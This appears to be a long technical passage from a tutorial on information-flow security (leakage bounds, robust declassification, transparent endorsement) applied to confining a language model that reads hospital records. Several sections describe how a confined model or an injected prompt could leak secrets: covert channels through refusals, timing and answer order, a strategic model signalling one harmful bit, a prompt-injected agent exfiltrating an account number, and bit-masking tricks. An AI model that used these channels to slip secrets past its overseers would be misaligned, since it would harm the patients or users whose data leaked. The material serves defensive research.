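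A leakage of zero can also mislead. Alvim and colleagues consider an imperfect test for a cancer that affects 1 person in 125. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 7% of healthy people. Whatever the result, the best guess is still "no cancer", so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%, which an insurer would want to know. With a gain function that gives more weight to the rare case, the expected gain rises by a factor of 1.83. This is the maximum for the test under the formula of Braun and colleagues, which adds the highest probability of each result: 0.90 for a positive result in someone with cancer and 0.93 for a negative result in someone without it.

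### Repeated questions

If the hospital answers n questions with k possible replies each, there are kⁿ possible sequences of replies, so the answers can carry up to n log₂ k bits in total. After 101 freely chosen counts, the total is about 1,007 bits, enough to reveal the HIV status of every patient. If the hospital set a lifetime limit of 50 bits per researcher, it could answer five such questions for each one.

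The sum of the bits released by each answer is only an upper bound on the total, because answers may overlap. *Quantification of Integrity*, by Clarkson and Schneider, gives an example in which one run of a program reveals the last binary digit of a number and the next run reveals the last two. The sum is three bits, but the observer has learnt only two.

The true total grows at a rate that depends on the questions. Smith returns to the contrast between testing a password and searching for a number by comparison. Each test has two outcomes, so each alone leaks one bit. But q equality tests divide the possible secrets into at most q + 1 groups, while q comparisons can produce 2^q groups. Twenty equality tests therefore leak at most 4.4 bits, while 20 comparisons can leak 20 bits. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) proves that in one class of interactive systems the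 flow always grows either logarithmically or linearly, and gives an efficient algorithm for telling which. The paper treats logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. A model that can choose every reply freely belongs with the linear cases, so a hospital that relies on counting bits has to assume that each reply leaks its full capacity.

### Refusals, timing and other outputs

These sums are valid only if they include everything an outsider can observe. Suppose the model answers an ordinary question if a certain patient has HIV and refuses if not. A system that logs the refusal as "nothing released" undercounts the release by one bit. Agent designs such as FIDES restrict a model's answers to types. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) puts the capacity of a typed message, one that must belong to a fixed set D of permitted values, at log₂(|D| + 1) bits,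 where |D| is the size of the set and the extra value allows for a rejected message. That extra value hardly changes the capacity for a count from 0 to 1,000, but it raises the capacity for a yes-or-no question from 1 bit to 1.58.

Timing can matter more. If the model can delay its reply by up to an hour and the researcher can tell the minute of arrival, the number of possible observations is 60 times larger, which adds 5.9 bits to the 9.97 for the count. The hospital can remove this channel by sending every reply, including refusals, at a fixed time that does not depend on the model.

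A filter that searches free text for the secret itself will miss other clues. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) measured how well response length, writing style and overall meaning reveal a secret in a model's context. The most informative clue was length for GPT-5.4 and how often each digit appeared for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 8,300-bit ceiling already includes information carried by wording and style, since both are properties of the token sequence.

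Messages that the user never sees also count toward the amount released. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model on a user's device that reads a private document and drafts text for a larger cloud model to check. Even the drafts that the larger model rejected had already reached the cloud. In a test with a secret six-digit code, the final answers never contained the code, but the complete code reached the cloud in 5 of 48 sessions.

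### What a budget costs

Yuan and colleagues built ADLER, a system that sends the cloud only the answer so far and keeps a ledger of how much the answer reveals about a private document. The cloud model proposes probabilities for the next token, and the device shifts them towards what the document supports. Larger shifts add more to the ledger's total. Once the total reaches a set limit, the device uses probabilities that do not depend on the document. The guaranteed limit covers what messages reveal through their content, but not through their timing.

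They tested ADLER on school mathematics problems after hiding all the numbers from the cloud. The smaller of their two local models solved 41% of the problems alone and 83% with ADLER and no limit on leakage. Uploading the full problems gave 92%. The counted leakage averaged 52 to 72 nats per answer, or roughly 75 to 104 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A limit of 64 nats kept about two-thirds of the gain, but with 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud achieved without the numbers. In one alternative, which sent the cloud nothing derived from the numbers, the cloud wrote a program for the masked problem and the device ran it on the real numbers. This method solved 69%. It is the same arrangement as having the hospital's model write a query for trusted code to run.

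The ledger also shows why the choice of measure matters. Yuan and colleagues calculate that a budget of 4 nats (about 5.8 bits) limits the chance of guessing a random six-digit code to 34%. Their budget limits an average, much as Shannon leakage does. If a release program instead stayed within 4 nats by allowing only 54 possible answers, the chance of guessing the code would be at most 54 in a million.

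*MNC* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for messages between agents under a cumulative disclosure budget. As the budget rose to 1.0 on the paper's scale, task success rose from 0.421 to 0.567 and leakage to the strongest attacker rose from 0.012 to 0.048. Doubling the budget from there increased leakage to 0.062 without further improving success.

### The same bound for influence

Counting possible answers also bounds what an untrusted source can make a system do. Clarkson and Schneider define contamination as the information about untrusted inputs that reaches trusted outputs. Their formula is the one for Shannon leakage, with "untrusted" replacing "secret" and "trusted" replacing "public". If a trusted program acts on a k-bit answer from a model and everything else is fixed, that answer can lead to at most 2ᵏ different outcomes.

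*Trident* (2026) enforces such a limit in a language-model agent. One model plans the agent's actions but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and answers the planner's questions, but has no permissions. The planner receives an answer only if it comes from a finite list of values, and a trusted program deducts the answer's capacity from a budget of β bits. Choosing among three approved vendors, for example, uses 1.58 bits. Failed queries and denied actions count against a separate budget of σ bits, since an attacker can trigger them deliberately.

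If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' randomness are fixed, the planner's behaviour depends only on these answers and signals, so an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) observable courses of action. If β is 10 and σ is 2, the maximum is 4,096. If both are zero, the attacker cannot change the course of action. The bound has a computer-checked proof. On 45 tasks designed to test agents that must read untrusted data, Trident completed between 54% and 74% under attack, depending on the model.

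A small number of possible outcomes is safe only if all of them are acceptable. A single bit can do great damage if a "yes" would send money to a criminal. Trident therefore also checks every action against a fixed policy. In the paper's main example, a message can influence which of three vendors gets paid, but the payment must go to the account on file and cannot exceed $5,000. The bit limit makes such a policy easier to write, because an engineer can examine 2 or even 1,001 possible answers in advance, but not 100,000⁵⁰⁰.

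### Converting equivalent answers to one form

Some of the choices a model makes in writing its output don't make the output more useful. Suppose the researcher also asks for ten relevant studies from a public list of 100. The model can put the same ten studies in 3,628,800 different orders, so it can signal up to 21.8 bits through the order alone. If a trusted program sorts the titles alphabetically, the order carries no extra information. The same program can standardise spelling, spacing and number formats. If a question has exactly one correct answer and trusted code can check it, the model can only choose whether to give that answer.

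Sorting does not affect which ten studies the model picks. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from 100, so the sorted list can still carry 44 bits. Most of these selections would be poor, but the hospital would need a precise test of relevance to rule them out, and many selections would probably pass it.

The method works best for data with a simple structure. No general procedure can decide whether two computer programs always behave the same way, so a trusted program cannot always reduce equivalent code to one form. The hospital could keep the code inside and let outsiders only run it. This would hide differences in how the model wrote the code, but the code's behaviour could still carry a signal. Prose is harder still. Another model can paraphrase an answer, but Schroeder de Witt cites earlier work arguing that paraphrasing does not remove signals carried by the meaning, and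 other work finding that it makes the text considerably less useful.

### The strategic confinement problem

If a covert channel could not be closed, Lampson's fallback was to limit its capacity and tolerate the remaining leak. Security courses still teach rules of thumb for how much leakage is acceptable. UC Davis' *Analyzing Covert Channels* rates one bit per hour as "probably harmless in most circumstances". But a patient's HIV status can be recorded in one bit, so a hospital leaking at that rate could reveal the status of 24 patients a day.

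Schroeder de Witt accepts that capacity limits how much information gets out, but denies that it limits the harm. The usual inference from a small leak to small harm assumes that the sender will not pick the most damaging information, which is reasonable for an ordinary program. When a badly written billing program leaks a few bits, nothing steers it toward a customer's credit score rather than an arbitrary fragment of the file.

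A strategic sender can reason about what the receiver would find most useful. The two may also share enough knowledge of the world to settle on the same fact without discussing it, as two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city might both go to the main railway station. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. If both expect the message to be about whether a certain person will default on a loan, it needs to contain only the answer, and that one bit may be enough to cause most of the harm that the whole file could.

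This may resemble data compression with shared knowledge as the codebook, but the sender also chooses what to preserve according to the harm it will do. Schroeder de Witt argues that this choice is the new element, since classical confinement already allows for any code.

Schroeder de Witt argues that systems of learnt agents have this problem in practice. An outside observer generally cannot predict the conventions they learn, and sufficiently capable agents can communicate in ways that are very hard to detect. He thinks a more capable overseer would not necessarily help, because better monitoring mainly helps to find channels and reduce their capacity, while more capable agents get better at using whatever capacity is left. The evidence for shared conventions comes from other studies, in which language models tended to make the same obvious choice in coordination games. He describes some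 of this evidence as preliminary, and his own paper presents an argument without experiments.

Quantitative information flow had already used gain functions to separate leakage from harm, as he acknowledges. But in those models the analyst specifies what the attacker values, whereas strategic agents can look for the most damaging fact themselves. The factor-of-k theorem still holds, since it covers every gain function, but it gives no protection when the fact is yes-or-no, because an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right needs only a factor of 2 to reach certainty.

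According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge or other means of coordination to single out a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

### Testing the conditions on a diagnosis

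Suppose one of the hospital's 1,000 patients is a well-known politician, and the most harmful fact to release is whether he has HIV. The model reads all the records and reports a number from 0 to 1,000, which the release program passes on.

If the hospital has good reason to trust the model, it may be able to assume that the model is not a strategic sender. The model might still leak the diagnosis by accident if it miscounts. The hospital cannot make this assumption about a model it confines because it doubts the model's aims. Testing may provide some evidence, but a strategic model might behave well during tests.

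Coordination would be difficult if the harmful fact concerned an obscure patient, because the receiver would not know whom the signal was about, and naming one patient out of 1,000 takes another 10 bits. The politician stands out, so the signal does not need to identify them. The researcher's email adds to the risk, because a dishonest researcher can use it to tell the model which fact to reveal and how. With this kind of prompt injection, the model does not need to be strategic, since the attacker has done the planning. An honest researcher would not know that the number contained a signal, but the hospital cannot tell from an email whether its author is honest or who else will see the reply.

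The capacity condition fails by a wide margin. If observers think there is a 1% chance that the politician has HIV, the entropy of the fact is

0.01 log₂ (1/0.01) + 0.99 log₂ (1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits.

Even a single yes-or-no answer has 12 times that capacity, and the count has more than 120 times as much. The condition is stricter for rare diagnoses because their entropy is lower. If the hospital mainly fears the theft of all 1,000 complete records, the count is far too small to carry them, since they might amount to millions of bits. Limiting capacity therefore protects well against bulk theft but poorly against the disclosure of a single diagnosis.

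Adding random noise to the number would reduce its capacity, but the model could still signal with a large difference, reporting 0 if the politician has HIV and 1,000 if he doesn't. Noise large enough to hide that difference would make the count useless. Schroeder de Witt argues more generally that, for a strategic sender, the channel has to carry almost nothing about the harmful fact, which in practice means removing it.

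Here the hospital can remove it by going back to trusted code that runs a query the model wrote before seeing any records. But if the criteria describe only the politician and include an HIV diagnosis, the correct count is 1 or 0, and the researcher learns whether the politician has HIV even when trusted code does the counting.

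## Who controls the release: robust declassification

The query about the politician is harmful because an outsider decides which count the trusted program releases. Robust declassification rules this out by requiring that an attacker can't influence what a program releases or whether it releases anything.

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced the property in *Robust Declassification* (2001), for an abstract system that moves from state to state. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (2004), Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic brought it into a programming language, where a compiler can check it. They published a longer version in 2006. The idea came from work on splitting one program across several computers, some of which an attacker may control. The owner of the data wants to know whether the attacker can use those computers to make the rest of the program declassify something it shouldn't.

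### Active and passive attackers

A passive attacker only watches a program's public output, while an active attacker also changes untrusted data or code. If a program is robust, the active attacker learns no more about the secrets than the passive one. This makes the program easier to review, as Myers and colleagues point out, because the reviewer has to judge only what the program releases when nobody interferes.

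They illustrate the property with one line of code, in which z is secret and x and y are public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Noninterference rejects this program because y can end up depending on z. Whether the program is robust depends on what the attacker can change. An attacker who can set x decides whether the program releases z. An attacker who can't set x might still be able to get another secret copied into z, even without being able to read z. If a password were copied there in place of a delivery address, the program would release the password. If the attacker controls neither x nor z, the program is robust, because nothing else affects what it releases.

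### Comparing four runs

Noninterference compares two runs of a program with different secrets. Robustness compares four, because it tries two attacks on each of two secrets. Write out(s, a) for what the attacker sees when the secret is s and the attack is a. The program is robust if, for all secrets s and s′ and all attacks a and a′,

out(s, a) = out(s′, a) implies out(s, a′) = out(s′, a′).

In words, if one attack leaves two secrets indistinguishable, no other attack may distinguish them. Here are four runs of the one-line program for an attacker who controls x, with y starting at 0:

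| Attack | z = 2 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Set x to false | y = 0 | y = 0 |
| Set x to true | y = 2 | y = 3 |

With x false, the attacker can't tell the two secrets apart, but with x true they can, so the program is not robust.

Myers and colleagues model an attack as code that the attacker inserts into marked gaps in a trusted program. This code can't change trusted variables or call declassify itself. Doing nothing also counts as an attack, but it would be a poor baseline for the others. In one of their examples, the program loops forever unless the attacker changes a variable. Changing it to −1 ends the loop and releases nothing, while changing it to 0 ends the loop and releases the secret. The definition disregards attacks that stop the program from finishing, so comparing each change with the untouched program would miss the flaw, but comparing the two changes with each other reveals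 it.

The definition also rules out using a password checker to launder secrets. The checker hashes a password, compares the result with a stored hash and declassifies the outcome. Suppose a program passes it an unrelated secret number in place of the password, and the attacker supplies the value to compare it with. If the attacker tries 0, the secrets 2 and 3 both produce "no match". If the attacker tries 2, the secret 2 produces a match and 3 does not. Myers and colleagues note that this program satisfies a typical definition of intransitive noninterference, because that definition does not depend on where the attacker's value came from.

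Robustness is so strict that it also rejects an ordinary password checker if a stranger types the guess. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) uses this strictness against brute-force guessing. Its declassify operation has no effect on the rest of the program when untrusted data reaches the operation.

### What the compiler checks

A compiler can't try every attack, so Myers and colleagues give it a rule about labels. The compiler keeps a label for each variable and another for the current point in the program. The second label combines the labels of all the conditions that determine whether execution reaches that point. Inside the branch of "if x then …", for example, it includes the label of x.

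The rule allows a declassification only if both the data and the point in the program are trusted, meaning that no attacker has influenced the value or the decision to release it. In the one-line program, both z and x must be trusted. Myers and colleagues proved that every program that passes their type system is robust.

An earlier rule by Zdancewic checked only whether the decision to declassify was trusted. It accepted a program that used an untrusted variable to choose which of two values to copy into y, and then always declassified y. The requirement that the declassified data also be trusted rules out such programs.

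The newer rule can be overcautious. If x is untrusted, it rejects

```
if x then y := declassify(z) else y := declassify(z)
```

even though this program releases z whatever the attacker does.

### The two-count attack

When trusted code counts the patients, the hospital's reply satisfies delimited release but violates the robustness rule. The count depends on the query, which came from a stranger's email, so the program declassifies an untrusted value.

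This matters in practice. Suppose the hospital refuses to answer any query that matches fewer than ten patients, which blocks the query about the politician alone. The researcher happens to know the date of birth of patient 17, which no other patient shares, and sends two requests:

1. How many patients have HIV? The reply is 41.
2. How many patients have HIV and were not born on that date? The reply is 40.

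The missing person is patient 17, who therefore has HIV. Equal counts would have shown that patient 17 does not have it. Statisticians call this a differencing attack. Both counts are correct, well above the minimum and of a kind the hospital permits. The harm comes from letting the attacker choose what is released, as with the card number that an attacker collects four digits at a time.

To apply the definition, let R be the real records and R′ the same records except that patient 17 does not have HIV.

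| Requests | Replies from R | Replies from R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Patients over 60, then patients over 70 | 312, 150 | 312, 150 |
| Patients with HIV, then the same without that date of birth | 41, 40 | 40, 40 |

The requests about age do not distinguish R from R′, but the requests about HIV do, so the arrangement is not robust. It already fails at the first HIV request, where the replies are 41 and 40. The researcher could learn little about patient 17 from that count alone, because they don't know how many of the other patients have HIV. Robustness is therefore stricter than the hospital needs for a single count. But the second request makes the first one dangerous, and a hospital that judges each request separately would miss this.

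One robust alternative is for the hospital to publish a fixed table of counts on the first of every month, using criteria its staff chose. No email could then affect what the hospital releases or when. However, the table probably wouldn't include the researcher's criteria. To let outsiders choose criteria, the hospital would have to endorse their choices, which gives a weaker guarantee called qualified robustness.

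### Leaks that robustness accepts

A program can leak any amount and still be robust, as long as the attacker cannot influence the leak. The monthly table would be just as robust if it contained both HIV counts, or all 1,000 patient records. In a minimal example from *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023), a program that always publishes its secret is robust, but one that publishes it only when an untrusted variable equals 1 is not, even though the second program never releases more than the first.

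A programmer can even make a program robust by adding a leak. If the one-line program published z at the start, an attacker's control of x would no longer matter, because every attack would reveal z anyway.

Sabelfeld and Sands observe that, under this definition, the expression inside declassify therefore does not limit what the program may release. Myers and colleagues intended robustness as only part of the answer. They expected it to be useful for examining policies about what a program may release, since such policies can have subtle weaknesses when there is an attacker. The hospital needs both kinds of policy. Delimited release would forbid publishing the records when only counts are permitted, and robustness would stop a stranger from choosing the counts. Neither would stop the staff from choosing a bad set of counts.

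The definitions from 2004 and 2006 also do not cover information that leaks through whether a program finishes. Cecchetti (2025), in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, gives the example of a phone app that shows nearby attractions. The app's server should learn only which region the user is in, but the developer's map-drawing code needs the exact location. Labels can prevent this code from sending the location anywhere, but the code could be written to hang only when the user is in certain places. Anyone who sees whether the app keeps running would then learn something about where the user is.

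Cecchetti extends robustness to cover progress, meaning whether the program produces any further visible output. The app may leak a little when a poor signal makes it hang, because an attacker can't influence the signal, but it may not leak through malicious code. Forbidding every leak of this kind would also rule out an app that sometimes hangs because of a poor signal. A computer has checked all of his theorems, and he believes these are the first machine-checked proofs about robust declassification. His definition covers whether another output appears but not when, so the hospital would still need to send its replies at fixed times.

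### Parties who distrust one another

The definition so far assumes a single attacker, with everyone else on the same side. *Decentralized Robustness* (Chong and Myers, 2006) extends it to people who each regard the others as possible attackers. The paper uses the decentralized label model, an earlier system by Myers and Barbara Liskov in which labels name the people concerned. The label "Alice → Bob" means that Alice allows Bob to read the data, and "Alice ← Bob" means that, as far as Alice is concerned, Bob may have influenced it. Alice herself can always read and influence the data. Her labels express only her own requirements, and people who do not accept her authority can disregard them.

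Their example is a series of ten sealed-bid auctions. Alice and Bob each submit a secret bid that only the auctioneer can read, and the program declassifies both bids after both are submitted. Alice worries that Bob might get her bid opened before he submits his own, and then always win with the lowest winning bid. She also worries that he might replace the contents of her bid variable with another of her secrets, such as her credit card number or her bid for the next auction, which the program would then publish. Bob has the same worries about Alice.

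Chong and Myers require that anyone who gains the ability to read data through a declassification must not have influenced the data or the decision to release it. This has to hold from every participant's point of view. Let L be the label before release, L′ the label after it, and pc the label of the current point in the program. For all participants p and q,

q ∈ readers(p, L′) and q ∉ readers(p, L) implies q ∉ writers(p, L) and q ∉ writers(p, pc),

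where readers(p, L) is the set of people who, according to p, may read data labelled L, and writers(p, L) is the set who may have influenced it. Chong and Myers derived a check from this rule that does not require a list of possible attackers, and built it into the compiler for Jif, a version of Java with information flow labels.

The auction passes the check. Declassification lets Bob read Alice's bid, but her label lists only the auctioneer as someone else who may have influenced it. The auctioneer controls when the bids open but could already read them, so the declassification reveals nothing new to him. Alice's assurance therefore depends on trusting the auctioneer.

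The decentralized label model already required an owner's authority for each declassification. Robustness also prevents owners from authorising a release that the recipient has influenced. In the hospital example, the check fails because the researcher who gains access to the count also wrote the email that determined it. The check would pass if a hospital pharmacist who can already read the records had chosen the criteria.

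### Prompt injection as a failure of robustness

In a prompt injection, an attacker's text can determine both whether an agent releases something and what it releases. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that looks up a user's private account number, then reads an email and summarizes it for the user. If the email is ordinary, the attacker sees nothing, whatever the account number is. If the email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with the account number in the address, and the model follows it, the attacker sees a different request for each account number. The attacker's choice of email therefore determines whether they can tell two account numbers apart, which is the same failure as in the one-line program.

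Robustness also rules out some agents that work as intended. In another of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The agent's plan has the same form as "if x then y := declassify(z)", where x is whether a stranger's email is a meeting request. The stranger decides whether the agent releases the calendar, so the plan is not robust unless Alice endorses the test.

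Dongol calls robust declassification the closest classical notion to his own, relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An injection counts as a leak only if it lets the attacker distinguish secrets that no email to the reference agent could distinguish. An email with the instruction "send your calendar" is therefore harmless, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. An email that gets the agent to add a password reset code causes a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code.

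This suits an assistant whose owner is happy with everything the plan can release. It would not protect patient 17, because the two-count attack needs no injection. Both requests are genuine, and a reference agent whose task is to answer such requests would send the same two counts. Relative security uses the task as the policy, so it permits any harm the task allows. Robustness rules out the two counts, but also the meeting reply.

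Dongol also shows how a model's answer can determine what leaks without containing any secret text. A quarantined model answers a question about an email, and the agent's plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so a check on the labels of outgoing data lets them through. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the attacker learns something about the notes from the number received. The typing rule for robustness would reject this plan because secret, untrusted data controls which message the agent sends, and the plan may not declassify that data.

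### When the restricted model makes the choice

In all these cases, the attacker is outside and the model can at worst be tricked. If the hospital confines the model because it doubts the model's aims, the attacker may be the model itself, which has read the secrets and chooses what to release. Relative security does not cover this case. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. He also excludes models that look at a secret before deciding whether to obey an instruction.

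The theory of Myers and colleagues covers such a model, but with a discouraging result. The model counts as attacker code in one of the program's gaps. Their proof allows this code to read secrets, provided that it writes its results only to variables labelled secret and untrusted. It cannot make a well-typed program release more than it should, but only because the program may never declassify anything the code has written.

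The four-run comparison gives the same result when the model's possible behaviours are treated as the attacks. A model that always reports 500 reveals nothing about the politician, but one that reports 1,000 if he has HIV and 0 if he doesn't reveals his diagnosis. Robustness therefore fails if the hospital releases a number that the model is free to choose. When the researcher was the only attacker, the hospital could restore robustness by having a doctor type in the criteria, but that doesn't help when the model itself is untrusted.

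A model that writes its query before it sees any records still chooses which permitted counts to release, and over two requests it could carry out the two-count attack itself.

Treating the model as a separate party in the decentralized version can hide the problem. Like the auctioneer, the model gains nothing new from a release, because it can already read the records. The researcher does gain something, but if someone else chose the criteria, the labels show no influence by the researcher, so the check passes even if the model writes down the politician's diagnosis. To prevent this, the hospital would have to name the researcher as a possible influence on everything the model writes, in case the two are coordinating, but the check would then block every release of the model's output to the researcher.

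A robust system thus cannot release an answer that an untrusted model chose, although such answers are the reason for running the model. Agent designers get around this by letting trusted code approve the model's choice. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value such as a time interval or a file path, but the value remains untrusted until trusted code standardizes and checks it. The code then releases it for only one field. In the hospital, such a program could compare each proposed query with earlier ones and refuse the second HIV count. Approving a query endorses it, and the query may itself contain a secret if the model has already read the records.

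## Endorsement, and output that is both secret and untrusted

When trusted code approves a model's query, it endorses that query. Strict robustness does not allow endorsement, so it rules out even a login page. Suppose a stored password is either "apple" or "melon". A stranger who tries "grape" gets the answer "no" in both cases, but one who tries "apple" learns which password is stored. The stranger's guess therefore affects what the program reveals. A password checker could be robust only if it ignored the guess or revealed the password whatever the guess was.

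### Qualified robustness

Myers and colleagues let a program endorse the guess before comparing it with the password. Under their weaker guarantee, qualified robustness, the attacker may affect what the program releases only by choosing the value that the program endorses. They express this mathematically by treating endorse as an operation that can return any value, and then comparing which outputs are possible.

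Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, found several faults in this approach. Because endorse can return anything, a branch that the real program never takes may count as reachable. A guarantee about possible outputs can also weaken when a programmer replaces an arbitrary choice with a particular one. The earlier definitions of robustness accept any program that never finishes, even if it releases secrets while running, so they are useless for servers that run indefinitely.

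### Attacker control and attacker impact

Askarov and Myers measure the attacker's influence directly. Take a program that publishes whether u is greater than h, where h is a secret number and the attacker sets u. If h is 7, three possible attacks work out as follows:

| Attacker sets u to | Published answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | h is at least 0 |
| 5 | no | h is at least 5 |
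| 10 | yes | h is less than 10 |

Attacker control is the set of attacks that would have led to the same releases as the actual one. A larger set means the attacker has less influence, because more of the available attacks have the same result. Before the program publishes its answer, the set contains every choice of u. Once it publishes "no", only choices up to 7 remain. A program is robust if the set never shrinks at a release, leaving aside attacks that only stop the program. This program is therefore not robust.

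The definition depends on the order of the outputs. The program would be robust if it published h itself and then the comparison, because the comparison would reveal nothing new, but not if it published the comparison first. Earlier definitions treat the two programs alike.

To allow for endorsement, Askarov and Myers exclude from the comparison any attack that leads to a different endorsed value. A password checker that endorses the guess then meets the definition, because two attackers who submit the same guess get the same reply.

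Attacker impact applies the same idea to integrity. It is the set of attacks that would have changed the trusted data in the same way, and here too a smaller set means a more powerful attacker. Endorsement has to cover every influence on the trusted data. If u₁ and u₂ are untrusted and t is trusted, the rules accept "t := endorse(u₂)" but reject "if u₁ then t := endorse(u₂)", because u₁ is not endorsed and lets the attacker decide whether the assignment happens.

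In practice a program usually endorses a value only after testing it. Askarov and Myers give the example of a service that holds new data under embargo. Each request includes a time, which the requester could set to a date after the embargo ends. A checked endorsement prevents this:

```
endorse(request_time) if request_time ≤ now
then if request_time ≥ embargo_time
     then return declassify(new_data)
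     else return old_data
else return old_data
```

The program treats the time as trusted only if it is not in the future. The test must not depend on any untrusted data except the value being tested. A program that endorsed u whenever it equalled another variable would fail if the attacker could set that variable too.

These rules limit who can influence an endorsement, but not what secrets the endorsed value may contain. One of Askarov and Myers's examples, a program for changing a password, endorses a new password that is both secret and untrusted.

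### Passing off the password as the guess

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, showed that this omission is dangerous. Their first example is another password checker:

```
check_password(guess):
    endorsed_guess := endorse(guess)
    result := (endorsed_guess = password)
    return declassify(result)
```

Suppose the programmer labels the guess secret as well as untrusted, because people's guesses are often close to their real passwords. The stored password is secret and trusted, so it may flow into a variable with that label. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can therefore call check_password(password). The comparison succeeds, and an attacker can log in without knowing the password.

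The older rules accept all of this. Copying the password into the guess is a permitted flow, and the program endorses the guess before it declassifies the result. The mistake is the endorsement, which treats the guess as something the attacker typed.

The remedy is to give the guess a less restrictive label, public and untrusted, where "public" means that the person guessing may read it. The password can no longer flow into the guess, so an attacker can submit the right password only by knowing or guessing it. Cecchetti and colleagues built their rules into a library for the programming language Haskell and used it to adapt a small web application for sharing memos. Its login code endorses the name and password a visitor submits, which is safe because the visitor can see both. It then declassifies the result of the comparison.

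### Bidding one more than a number you cannot read

The same mistake lets Bob cheat in a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob both trust the auctioneer, and the bids carry a label under which nobody may read them until both bidders agree. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice sends her bid of 50 to the auctioneer.
2. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice can't change it later, and broadcasts it in sealed form.
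3. Bob sends a bid that he computes as Alice's bid plus one.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and broadcasts it too.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids. Bob has bid 51 and wins.

Bob never learns Alice's bid before the end, but he always wins by the smallest possible margin. Some encryption schemes let him add one to a number he can't read, because anyone can turn an encrypted number into the encryption of a related number without decrypting it. Cryptographers call such schemes malleable, and Cecchetti and colleagues took the name of their property from this term. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives an everyday example. On a Unix computer, a program with permission to write to a file but not to read it can still blank out a page or add text to the end.

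Again, the label on the bids was too restrictive. If Alice's bid has a label that lets her read it, and Bob's has one that lets him read it, a value computed from Alice's bid can no longer flow into Bob's. Kanniwadi and Myers point out that the higher confidentiality label made the auction less secure.

### A confined agent that undoes a mask

A third example, which Cecchetti and colleagues took from a 1990 paper by Wittbold and Johnson, is closer to the problem of a confined model. A program repeatedly picks a secret random bit x and shows it to an agent H, which has access to secrets. H returns a bit y, and the program publishes x ⊕ y, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Since x is random and outsiders don't know it, the published bit should look random whatever y is.

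But H knows x. If H wants to leak a bit z of some other secret, it returns y = z ⊕ x. The program then publishes

x ⊕ (z ⊕ x) = z.

H can leak another bit every time the loop repeats. To pass a check for robust declassification, the program must first endorse y, and this endorsement allows the leak.

### Transparent endorsement

In all three examples, a program endorses a value that may depend on secrets the value's author was not allowed to read. Cecchetti and colleagues call writing such a value an opaque write. Under their rule, transparent endorsement, a program can endorse data only if everyone who may have influenced the data was allowed to read everything the data may depend on.

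H is no exception, even though it can read the secrets it uses. The label on y gives it no integrity, so anyone may have influenced y, including the outsider who sees the published bits. That outsider was not allowed to read H's secrets, so the program is not allowed to endorse y.

Transparent endorsement is the mirror image of robust declassification. With four labels, the two typing rules are as follows:

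| | Declassify | Endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Label before | secret, trusted | public, untrusted |
| Label after | public, trusted | public, trusted |
| Label of the decision to do it | public, trusted | public, trusted |
| What the rule prevents | an attacker choosing which secret the program releases | a secret affecting which value the program trusts |

The decision's label includes every condition that determines whether the program reaches that line, so a program can't declassify or endorse anything inside a branch that depends on secret or untrusted data.

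For richer labels, both rules reduce to one test, which Cecchetti states in his later paper on progress leakage: downgrading is secure only when everyone who can influence the data can also read it. Of the four labels, only "secret, untrusted" fails this test. In the insecure auction, Bob's bid fails it because he can influence the bid but isn't allowed to read it.

### Comparing four runs again

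The security conditions behind the two rules compare the same four runs, with two secrets and two attacks. Eilers, Matache and Rehman (2019), in *Security-Typed Languages*, their notes on a lecture by Myers, draw the runs as the corners of a square. Robust declassification fixes the attack and asks whether an observer can tell the secrets apart. Transparent endorsement fixes the secret and asks whether the attacks lead to different trusted data. Write trusted(s, a) for the trusted data that results from secret s and attack a. The requirement is that, for all s, s′, a and a′,

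trusted(s, a) = trusted(s, a′) implies trusted(s′, a) = trusted(s′, a′).

In words, if two attacks have the same effect on trusted data under one secret, they must have the same effect under any other. Here is the bid that the auctioneer endorses for Bob:

| Alice's secret bid | Bob bids 51 | Bob bids one more than Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 80 | 51 | 81 |

Bob's two strategies lead to the same endorsed bid if Alice bids 50, but to different ones if she bids 80. Alice's secret therefore affects how much influence Bob has over a trusted value, so the auction fails the test.

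Taken literally, the comparison is too strict. Suppose a secret answer, yes or no, determines which of two words a program publishes, and the attacker supplies both words:

| Attacker supplies | Secret is yes | Secret is no |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue | red | blue |
| red, red | red | red |

The attacker has no control over what the program declassifies or when. The program still appears to violate robust declassification, because the first attack distinguishes the two secrets and the second does not. The second fails because the attacker supplies the same word twice. Cecchetti and colleagues call this an inept attack and exclude it from the comparison, along with its counterpart for endorsement, in which an attacker chooses between two secret values that happen to be the same.

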